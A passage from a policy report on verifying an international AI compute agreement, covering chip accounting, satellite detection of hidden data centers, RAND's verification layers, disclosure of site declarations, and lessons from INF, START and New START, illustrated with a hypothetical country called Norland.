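Foreign sales records do not cover China's own production. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Without access to Chinese factories, Washington would have to enter an estimate like this under receipts, and an error of 50,000 chips would be nearly as large as Norland's whole gap. Sales of chip-making machines could help set an upper limit on production, since few companies make the most advanced ones. That limit would become less reliable as China built more of its own machines.

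### Looking for data centers from above

A large data center is hard to hide completely. Builders clear land and connect the site to high-voltage power lines. Almost all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, so the site also needs rows of fans, chillers or cooling towers.

Epoch AI used these features in a public database it launched in November 2025. Its analysts count and measure the cooling units in satellite images to estimate a site's power capacity. If each cooling unit at Fenmoor could remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, for example, 20 units would suggest a 30-megawatt site. The analysts compare their power estimate with building permits and company statements, and use the site's power to estimate its computing capacity.

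Epoch's database first covered 13 large American sites, which Epoch estimated had about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. A 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues, based mainly on public reports, covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total. Both projects could use information that owners had published, but a government hiding a site would publish nothing and might put it in an existing building. xAI put its first Colossus cluster in a former appliance factory in Memphis and said the work took 122 days, so satellites may have only a few months to detect a conversion.

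Other buildings also use a lot of power and need cooling. Suppose a country has 2,000 industrial buildings that draw more than 30 megawatts, five of which are secret AI data centers. If analysts correctly flag 90 percent of the secret sites and wrongly flag 5 percent of the other buildings, they will flag about 104 buildings, of which only four or five are secret data centers. Inspecting all of them would take more than 18 months at 67 inspections a year, the number suggested earlier for Norland, and would leave no inspections for declared sites during that time.

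Chip accounts can narrow the search. Norland's 40,000 missing chips would need about 80 megawatts, at 2 kilowatts each including cooling. Analysts could look first for buildings that can draw about that much power and have recently added power lines or cooling. If the owner had split the chips among 80 small sites, each would need only one megawatt, and satellites would probably miss them. But the chips would be much less useful for a large training run unless very fast connections linked the sites.

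Satellites are better at finding one large cluster than many small ones. Baker and his co-authors at RAND treat satellite images and public information as supplements to their main methods.

### RAND's six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines six methods, or "layers". It covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

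| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they do for confidential analysis | Governments may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, to check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Analysis probably needs a separate, trusted cluster |
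| Whistleblower programs | Staff can safely report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in staff accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

One paper divides verification into checking declared uses of computing power and making sure there are no undeclared ones. Undeclared uses include unreported work at known data centers and any work at hidden ones. The paper argues that each layer of verification, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that using several would guard against the failure of one.

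This backup is weaker for hidden sites, because a network tap or power meter can monitor only the equipment it is attached to. A chip that needed regular permission to keep working would be harder to use in secret, but Baker and colleagues urge caution about tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

The three methods that rely on people can cover hidden sites from the start. If 200 people know about a secret data center and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. With 50 people, the chance falls to 39 percent. The true chance could be much lower, since a government would choose loyal staff and could threaten their families. Staff loyalty would also make interviews less useful, so whistleblowing and interviews could fail together.

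Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in verification, and say they found a plausible way to address every implementation problem they identified. But they also say that cheaters could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research has advanced substantially. Their working paper draws on existing research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, and had not been through formal peer review.

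Unsolved problems include showing from network data that a cluster ran only its declared work, checking that a chip matches its published design, and building server enclosures that reveal tampering. The paper recommends funding, pilot projects and tests in which experts try to defeat the systems. Methods that rely on people need much less preparation, so an agreement signed in the next few years would have to depend mainly on them, along with inspections and chip accounts, to find hidden sites.

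## Secrecy and private ownership

An inspector who opens a server to read a serial number also sees how the operator has wired and cooled the rack, and may see whose equipment is next to it. Missile inspectors could also have learned more than they needed to, so the treaties included detailed rules to limit this. But those rules were written on the assumption that the host government could order access to any site, and most data centers are privately owned.

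### Limits on what inspectors saw

INF inspectors could enter only spaces large enough to hold a declared item, and they could not take anything apart. The inspection protocol, posted by the Federation of American Scientists, let them examine missiles only from the outside. If the inspected country said a container held one missile, and the container was too small for two, inspectors could measure it but not open it. They could weigh or look inside a large container that the country said held no banned missile.

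Escorts decided how inspectors moved around and could watch them use their equipment. Inspectors could not disclose what they had learned without their own government's permission, even after they left the job.

The host examined the visitors' equipment each time it entered the country, to make sure it could serve only the treaty's purposes. Between visits the equipment stayed in a locked store that neither side could open alone. If an escort objected to an instrument, the team leader could argue for it. If the escort remained unconvinced, the team had to leave it behind, and both leaders recorded their views for their governments, according to a later agreement also hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. When inspectors wanted a photograph, an escort took it with the visitors' instant camera, which produced two prints, so the host had a copy of every picture that left the site.

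Warheads needed more protection, so the START I annexes, as posted by the Federation of American Scientists, let the host country remove a missile's nose cone out of the inspectors' sight and cover the warheads. The inspectors could measure any hard covers first. They then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered shapes from a spot within five meters, chosen by an escort. Afterwards they could check the vehicle or work area for removed warheads. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* notes that New START required a separate cover for each warhead because one large cover could have hidden the number.

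Most of these rules would work in a data center. Operators could examine the inspectors' equipment, keep a copy of every record and cover the cables and labels that inspectors do not need to see. The size rule would not work, because a chip fits in a desk drawer, so inspectors could demand to open almost anything. The power test for buildings on a campus could also apply to single rooms. With a threshold of 20 kilowatts, inspectors could enter every room that could run 16 H100s, but not most offices. Chips in storage use no power, so storerooms would need a separate rule.

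Equipment is a harder problem, because inspectors who connect a laptop to a server might leave with a copy of a trained model, a risk that a tape measure does not pose. For a speed test, the operator could supply the computer and the inspectors could supply the program, after each side had examined both.

### What the public could learn

The INF memorandum, which was public, gave Postavy's coordinates. START I made less information public, probably because its missiles would stay in service. Article VIII, in Equipo Nizkor's copy, let each government publish the September 1990 data, but not coordinates or site diagrams unless both agreed. The US Senate received copies of the diagrams for its information, according to FAS.

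In 1994 the parties set rules for publishing later notifications, which the U.S. Department of State lists by type:

| Rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| May publish three months after the activity ends | Six-monthly updates, eliminations, new facilities |
| The same, unless the sender asks for longer | Relocations of mobile launchers, dispersals, transfers to other countries |
| May not publish | Unique identifiers, accidental losses, changed site boundaries |

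Coordinates and people's names stayed secret in every notification. Under New START, each government could publish data on its own forces, but it needed the other side's agreement to publish coordinates, unique identifiers or site diagrams, according to *Where is the New START data* (2011). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the two governments had published their totals twice a year under START I.

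None of this weakened verification, because both governments still received all the data. A data-center agreement could likewise give the other party exact entries and the public delayed totals. The delay would protect companies fairly well, because a three-month-old figure for a leading system would be well out of date.

Companies also have to worry about competitors seeing their data, which missile makers did not. Hercules and the Votkinsk plant never competed for customers, so neither lost business if the rival government knew its output. But an official who reads Fenmoor's entry could pass it to a competing cloud company in the official's own country. The agreement would need to let only named officials see the data and require each country to punish leaks to industry.

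### Who can open the doors

Lifflander (2012) recalls in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* that INF brought foreign inspectors to a private company's plant, the Hercules factory at Magna. But Hercules was making missiles for the US government, so Washington had plenty of influence over it, and the inspectors stayed at the gates.

At Fenmoor, the property fund controls the building and the hosting company controls the servers. The data in Hall 1 belongs to a foreign AI developer, whose contract may bar outsiders from touching the machines. A government that orders the hall opened to outsiders could force the hosting company to break that contract, and the developer's government might object.

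Under the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, the US government needs a warrant to inspect a private plant without the owner's consent. If another country has requested the inspection because it suspects a violation, the warrant requires probable cause. A court could easily take longer to issue a warrant than the nine hours that INF escorts had to bring inspectors to a site. Governments could avoid most of this delay by making advance consent to inspections a condition of running a large data center and requiring every lease to include that consent. Existing leases would need a transition period.

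It is often unclear who operates a data center. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 775 built and planned data-center projects outside the United States. They used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% |
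| Operator from the host country, outside China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign operator | 12% | Negligible |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies account for three-quarters of the investment with a known operator. The figures are approximate, the data end in the third quarter of 2024, and public sources contain little about projects in China. The researchers began by searching for "sovereign compute projects" in each country, which probably turned up more government-backed projects than a random sample would. That may be why public, private and mixed ownership appear in similar numbers. The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or sold cloud services from it, so the data do not distinguish a site's landlord from its tenant.

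Even so, the study shows that requiring declarations to name each project's owner and operator would add new information, because public sources did not name an operator for more than half the projects.

Governments could also get information through their own companies. A government normally has authority over buildings on its territory, but it can also claim authority over its companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues point out that the United States and China both have laws requiring their companies to hand over data stored in other countries. If another country declared a site run by an American company, the United States could order the company to report the same site and compare the two accounts. This would help most in countries outside the agreement. American companies were the only identified operators, by investment, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in eight. Host countries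 may resent such orders, especially those that built data centers to escape foreign control. China might also object that the United States could check far more of the world's sites this way than China could.

### Location, hardware and workload

A full declaration exposes three kinds of secret, and they differ in how much protection they need.

*Location* is the least sensitive, because most large sites are already public or visible from above. Military sites and small clusters are exceptions.

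*Hardware* reveals commercial plans. A competitor could learn from Fenmoor's entry how many chips the hosting company can rent out, which supplier it prefers and how much spare power it has for expansion. A rival government could add up the entries to estimate how much computing power the country could mobilize in a crisis.

The *workload*, meaning what runs on the chips, reveals research and customers. The timing and size of a training run may show when a developer will release its next model, and a developer's data and code are among its most valuable property.

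The table shows which secret each part of the site entry exposes, and what inspectors would lose if it gave less away.

| Field | Secret exposed | Less revealing version | Cost to verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates and outline | Location | Exact for the other party, region only for the public | Outsiders cannot point out missing sites |
| Chip models and numbers | Hardware | Bands of 10,000 chips | National accounts no longer balance |
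| Serial numbers | Hardware | A sealed list that stays at the site | Analysts cannot search for duplicates between visits |
| Power capacity | Hardware | Nearest 10 megawatts | The outside check is off by up to 3,600 chips |
| Links to other sites | Hardware, partly workload | Only whether a link exceeds the limit | Inspectors cannot judge how well the sites work together |
| Tenants and remote users | Workload | A code number for each customer | Someone trusted must keep the key |

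Declaring chip counts in bands instead of exact numbers would weaken the declarations most. Fenmoor would declare "20,000 to 30,000 chips" and could then add 9,700, almost half its present stock, without making a false entry. Across Norland's 130 large sites, bands of that width would leave the total uncertain by 1.3 million chips, more than 30 times the 40,000 newer chips that Norland's accounts showed as missing. The parties should therefore give each other exact numbers and publish only the bands.

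Serial numbers are easier to protect. The operator can run the list through a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any file into a short string, and give the inspectors only the string. Changing a single number in the list would produce a different string. Nobody outside sees a serial number until the inspectors arrive. The operator then shows them the list, and they repeat the calculation to confirm that it is the original and draw their sample from it. However, an owner could list the same chip at two sites, and analysts could not detect this by comparing the two strings. Hashing each number separately would expose the duplicate, but serial numbers follow patterns, so a rival could hash every possible number and recover the list. Mixing a secret key into each calculation would prevent that, provided a joint body held the key.

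Code numbers for tenants would also require such a body. If each tenant kept one code across all sites, the body could see that a single developer was renting chips in five places, while the rival government would see only the code.

### Daley's argument about assurance and exposure

In August 2026, Daley argued in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defense and foreign policy, that these problems make one another worse. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance. To check a declared run, inspectors might want to know how many chips took part, how they were connected and what data passed between them. The inspectors could also learn which sites do national-security work, where the inspected country is short of computing power and how its best laboratory organizes training.

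This builds on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because access good enough to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the trade-off depends on the technology. Missile silos are easy to recognize and stand apart from civilian industry, whereas a fermenter in a commercial plant can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places data centers between the two because they are large and visible, but one cluster may serve customers, researchers and the military.

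The essay's own argument is that better software helps inspectors detect a banned training run but also extracts more information from harmless-looking data. A series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and, combined with power use, job advertisements and satellite images, when its next model is due. A rival can also store the data and analyze it again years later with better tools. If the host shares less information to prevent this, more doubt remains about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand stricter checks.

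The nuclear test ban negotiations show that even small doubts can block an agreement. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Daley proposes a standard called "filterability". Inspectors should be able to separate the finding on compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to verify what they collected, kept and passed on. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this is possible against a determined government. The argument also depends on both countries wanting the warning an agreement would give them. A country that expects a lead in AI to be permanent and decisive has little reason to join, however well the filter works.

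### How far the nuclear precedent answers it

Baker had pointed out three years earlier that Washington and Moscow disclosed even the locations of their weapon bases. This is a convincing reply on location. It is also somewhat convincing on hardware, because both sides disclosed the number of missiles at each base.

The START and INF precedent does not extend to AI workloads. The treaties never required anyone to reveal warhead designs, war plans or targets, and the covers on the warheads were meant to protect such secrets. Baker doesn't claim otherwise. His optimism assumes methods that protect the data, and he uses the nuclear record only to argue that states would tolerate the remaining risk of having inspectors nearby. He and Daley disagree less about workloads than it first appears.

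The treaties offer an answer to Daley's worry about better analysis, which is to limit what inspectors collect. In 1988, inspectors took home tape measurements and instant photographs. Analysts with modern computers could learn little more from those than analysts could then. The worry applies mainly to detailed digital records.

If Fenmoor's chips answered the electronic roll call every day, the other side would have 90 counts each quarter and could work out failure rates, repairs and deliveries. A sealed device could instead report once a quarter whether the count had matched the declaration throughout, giving the other side only a yes or no. But the other side might then learn of a diversion up to 90 days late, after a large training run had finished. A device that reported immediately when the count fell too far would reduce the delay and still send nothing in a normal quarter.

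Checking workloads without seeing them is harder. Several of the methods that RAND researchers and others proposed in 2025 would work roughly like this:

1. Chips or network devices record what the cluster does, and the recording stays encrypted at the site.
2. The operator declares what work it did.
3. A separate cluster, which both sides have examined, repeats a few randomly chosen parts of that work.
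4. The cluster reports only whether the results match the recording, and then erases its copy.

This is close to what Daley asks for. The difficulty is the trusted cluster. The operator has to be sure it contains no hidden channel for sending data out, and the inspectors have to be sure nobody has rigged it to always report a match. Nuclear engineers have faced the same problem with *information barriers*, devices that measure a warhead's radiation and show only a green or red light. Britain and Norway built prototypes together, but no arms-control treaty has used one.

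The first agreement should require declarations of location and hardware, for which the precedent is strong, and leave workload checks and any ban on particular training runs to a later stage.

### A site list as a target list

A list of a country's most important data centers might also help someone attack them. Data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

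Declaring coordinates would add little to the danger of attack, since a government able to strike a large data center can usually find it already. Declaring chip counts would add more, because they would help an attacker choose targets. If an attacker could hit only ten of Norland's 130 large sites, exact counts would identify the ten with the most chips, whereas estimates from power use could be wrong by a factor of two.

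The missile precedent is only partly reassuring about whether declaring a data center's location would expose it to attack. Each side had already aimed weapons at the other's missile bases, and concrete protected the silos. Mobile missiles could leave their declared garages in a crisis, and START I let their owner stop reporting their locations. A data center cannot move, and its transformers and cooling units usually stand in the open. Nuclear power stations are more comparable to data centers, and nearly all states disclose where theirs are.

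Countries that exchange site lists can also promise not to attack the listed sites. India and Pakistan signed such an agreement in 1988 and have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, through several periods of fighting. Neither inspects the other's sites, so the lists may be incomplete, but each government evidently considers the promise worth the disclosure. A data-center agreement could protect declared sites in the same way, which would give governments a reason to declare them. The promise might not hold in a major war, and it would be hard to apply to a data center that also served the armed forces.

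Negotiators can reduce the risk further by leaving out details that help an attacker more than an inspector. A site diagram has to show the boundary and every building that inspectors may search, but it can omit which transformer supplies which hall and where fuel for the backup generators is stored. Inspectors can look at those during a visit without taking away a drawing of them.

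## Settling disputes, and what happens when a party stops reporting

In the hypothetical inspection described earlier, American inspectors read the number 4431 on a missile at a Russian base where the database listed missile 4420. The United States would first ask Russia for an explanation. If the answer was unconvincing, it could take the matter to a commission of officials from both governments.

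### The three commissions

| | INF | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Special Verification Commission | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | Bilateral Consultative Commission |
| Active members after 1991 | United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | The same five | United States and Russia |
| Meetings | When a party asked | When a party asked, with special sessions for urgent concerns | At least twice a year, unless both sides agreed otherwise |

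The INF commission could "resolve questions relating to compliance" and agree on measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness" (treaty text quoted in Arms Control Law, *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute*, 2016). Later commissions could do both and also settle how the rules applied to a new kind of weapon. But the commissions could act only by agreement, so a government accused of cheating could block any finding against it.

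The power to improve the treaty let officials change procedures without another ratification. The INF commission used it at its first session, in June and July 1988, when it provisionally adopted the inspection procedures negotiators had worked out that spring. According to the official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides carried out more than 200 inspections before they signed the commission's own rules in December. The commission's discussions were confidential, but documents recording the results were confidential only if both sides wanted them to be.

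Much of the START I commission's work was routine. One of the U.S. State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements* added a designation for each missile parking site to the declaration. In 1995 the American delegation thanked Russia for responding to a complaint about flying inspectors in AN-12 aircraft unfit for passengers, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002). By October 2009 the commission had reached Agreement 56, on closing down the monitoring at Votkinsk. A diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009) reproduces the agreement.

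START I also had a procedure for urgent concerns. A party with such a concern asked for a special session and described the problem. The other party could propose a solution, such as a *visit with special right of access* to a place that ordinary inspections did not cover. Either could ask for more information, and the other had seven days to reply. They could cancel the session if they agreed on a solution; otherwise it could last up to 30 days. An American commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists says this had no precedent in recent arms control, but it compares the visits to suspect-site inspections that the host has a right to refuse.

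### How the CargoScan dispute became a procedure

The dispute over CargoScan, the X-ray system at Votkinsk, began at the factory gate in late February 1990. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered Soviet objections about safety and the storage of recordings by citing the treaty and the verification agreement of December 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990), the underlying worry was that the machine might photograph more of a missile than its dimensions.

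The two sides agreed to keep the first railcar under constant American watch while their governments considered the problem. Peterson later used his treaty right to have the missile's canister opened, so the Americans could still check the missile without a scan.

After Secretary of State James Baker protested, George Look, the US defense secretary's representative at the Special Verification Commission, led the American experts to Votkinsk. They and their Soviet counterparts agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could do under the treaty.

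This dispute was fairly easy to settle because both governments accepted that the treaty allowed a scanner. They were also close to finishing START I, and the Los Angeles Times reported concern in Washington that critics would use the episode against START I. Even so, a question about X-rays and magnetic tape had to go to the two foreign ministers. Smaller problems usually went from the site to the governments and then to the commission.

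### The end of the INF Treaty

The commission failed to settle the later dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile. The United States called a meeting in October 2016, and the commission met in Geneva that November for the first time since 2003 (Tabirian, 2016, *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week*). It met again in December 2017. Both times, Russia denied that it had broken the treaty, although the United States had given it the coordinates of the tests and the names of companies that developed the missile.

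In a statement published by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, a State Department spokesman said that the parties were still exchanging INF notifications in 2012, 25 years after the treaty's signing. By then, according to the United States, Russia had been secretly developing the 9M729 for several years.

An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that the commission arrange for Russia to exhibit the 9M729 missile. Experts could examine the size of its fuel tanks, which affects its range, while Russia covered unrelated parts. In January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the missile if the United States would show that its missile-defense launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American negotiator, Andrea Thompson, said an inspection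 could not confirm the missile's range. Russia then displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers and the press, but no American or NATO officials came.

The United States suspended its participation in the INF Treaty on February 2, 2019, and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own participation the same day, and the treaty lapsed on August 2.

An exhibition might have narrowed the dispute, but it was a weak remedy by 2019. Russia had already deployed the missile in several battalions, and inspectors could not have been sure that the one on display matched those in the field. Trump also cited China's absence as a reason for leaving the treaty, so a settlement with Russia might not have saved it.

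### How New START stopped working

New START broke down in stages. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) and its later reports to Congress give the American account of most of these stages.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Inspections stop because of the COVID-19 pandemic |
| June 2022 | The United States is ready to host inspectors again |
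| August 2022 | Russia refuses an American inspection |
| February 28, 2023 | Russia gives formal notice of its suspension and stops sending notifications |
| March 2023 | Washington proposes an emergency session of the commission, and Russia refuses |
| March 30, 2023 | Neither side sends its six-monthly update |
| June 1, 2023 | The United States stops sending treaty notifications, revokes inspectors' visas and withholds flight-test data |
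| February 5, 2026 | The treaty expires |

Putin said that Russia could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The United States replied that the suspension was legally invalid and that the treaty still bound Russia. It called its own measures proportionate and reversible, and said they were meant to bring Russia back into compliance. Russia did not return to compliance in the 32 months before the treaty expired.

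Some notices continued because they did not depend on New START. The United States still announced missile launches under the 1988 agreement and major exercises under a 1989 agreement, and Russia said it would keep announcing launches too. These notices reduce the risk that one side will mistake a test for an attack. Both governments also said they would respect New START's limits.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains what Washington could no longer learn:

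- how many warheads Russia had deployed, in total and at each base
- whether the declared number was right on the missiles that inspectors chose, up to ten a year
- which missiles had gone into storage or come out of it, taking their warheads off the total or adding them back
- which weapons Russia had destroyed or converted

Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The State Department concluded with "high confidence" that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale in 2024, but said that it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at times. The evidence is classified, but with no inspections or data exchange, it must have come mainly from satellites and other intelligence. Analysts can count silos, submarines and bombers in satellite images, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The department added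 that inspections and data exchange would not have removed all the uncertainty.

Moscow lost the same kind of access, though it could still read what Washington published. In May 2023 the United States released its totals, a small part of the data it had withheld. The 2025 report also states that the United States eliminated six land-based missiles and eight first stages of submarine missiles in 2024, but it gives no such figures for Russia.

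The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that both sides saw a need to start talks soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). American officials wanted China included. Ten months later there were still no negotiations, as the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes.

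### What a halt would do to a chip declaration

Twenty-two months after Russia stopped reporting, the United States could still rule out a large violation, partly because missile forces change slowly. A chip count goes out of date much faster. In the year after its baseline, Norland received 1.7 million chips and shipped or destroyed 800,000. If each older chip counts as one H100 and each newer one as 2.5, its declared computing power rose from 5 million H100-equivalents to 7.9 million. A rival that received no reports that year and relied on the baseline would have underestimated Norland's computing power by more than a third.

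Satellites would correct only part of this error, because they could detect a new hall but not new chips in an existing one. Suppose Fenmoor's operator replaced all its hardware with chips that draw 2 kilowatts each and are 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The site might look unchanged from above, but the same 28 megawatts would then run 14,000 chips with the computing power of 35,000 H100s, nearly twice the declared figure.

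Copying the American response to Russia would also be risky. If one government withheld its declaration and the other did the same in response, within months neither would have usable information about the other's computing power. A government could instead keep reporting for another 90 days while it pressed for an explanation. Its companies would object to revealing their hardware and getting nothing in return, so the period would have to be short.

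The launch notices survived, which suggests that the most urgent messages belong in a separate agreement. The channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed on for AI incidents should not depend on a chip declaration, because both governments would need it most after the declarations stopped.

### Automatic deadlines for clarification

START I's seven-day rule could apply to data centers almost unchanged. If 5,000 chips failed to respond to a roll call, the host government would have a week to explain, and the commission would then meet. That meeting should start within days, whereas the U.S. State Department's *JCIC Agreements* allowed ordinary sessions to start up to 30 days after the date a party proposed.

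A party can meet a deadline for replying without revealing the truth. In 2023, Russia promptly refused the American request for an emergency session. The process may also be too slow. At 40 percent of top speed, Fenmoor would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 16 days, so it could finish one run of that size and most of another during a 30-day special session.

A deadline would be more useful if missing it had a consequence that took effect without further agreement. The chips could count against the host's limit until inspectors saw them, as in the rule suggested for missing chips in the baseline. The other side could also gain an extra inspection. Governments would accept such penalties more readily if they were small, since a slow repair firm or a bankrupt tenant will cause some missed deadlines.

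### A body that can revise definitions

Faster chips and better training methods would make a fixed threshold on computing power obsolete, so Baker suggests updating it as algorithms improve to keep it covering high-risk development. The treaty commissions offer a partial precedent for such updates. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 to the JCIC Protocol* incorporates changes that the START I commission agreed in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up. A party had 30 days after receiving such an agreement to explain any objection, and in some cases the rules presumed its consent. New START's commission also amended the rules on sharing flight-test data.

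Under New START, the commission could change the treaty's protocol only if the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Adding a designation to a list of parking sites is a small change, but lowering the chip threshold in an AI agreement could bring hundreds of companies under inspection, and legislators could reasonably say they had never approved that.

A government could also block revisions by staying away from meetings. New START's parties had to decide each year how many missile launches to share data on. This was a routine item at the commission's fifth session in February 2013. When Russia later refused to meet, the parties made no decision, and the exchange of launch data stopped.

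An AI agreement could avoid both problems with a formula that legislators approve at the start. Each January, the threshold would change with the measured speed of new chips and the efficiency of training methods, up to a yearly maximum. The technical body would handle new designs that did not fit the formula, and the existing definition would stay in force until the body agreed on another. The parties would still argue about the measurements, especially of training efficiency, because companies keep their best methods secret.

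### Monitoring without the other side's consent

After Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, the United States relied on sources that the suspension could not cut off. Baker lists several such methods, including satellites, human sources, intelligence from other governments and the monitoring of purchases. Monitoring purchases may be the most valuable method for chips, because foreign manufacturers could keep reporting their sales after the buyer's government stopped reporting. Each government could also keep collecting reports from its own companies abroad.

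As in the baseline, sales records would help Washington more than Beijing. The State Department's experience suggests that large violations are easier to rule out from remote sources than small ones. Devices inside a data center could provide more precise data, but a government that had stopped cooperating could disconnect them. Inspectors would still know when the signal had stopped.

Panda and McKeon argue that politics has been a greater obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and they expect the same for AI. A government determined to hide its data centers might accept the suspicion that follows. It would also be freer to hide them once an agreement had ended. New START's bans on interfering with satellites and on concealment that would impede verification expired with the treaty. Negotiators could put the equivalent promises for data centers in a separate agreement with a longer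 term.
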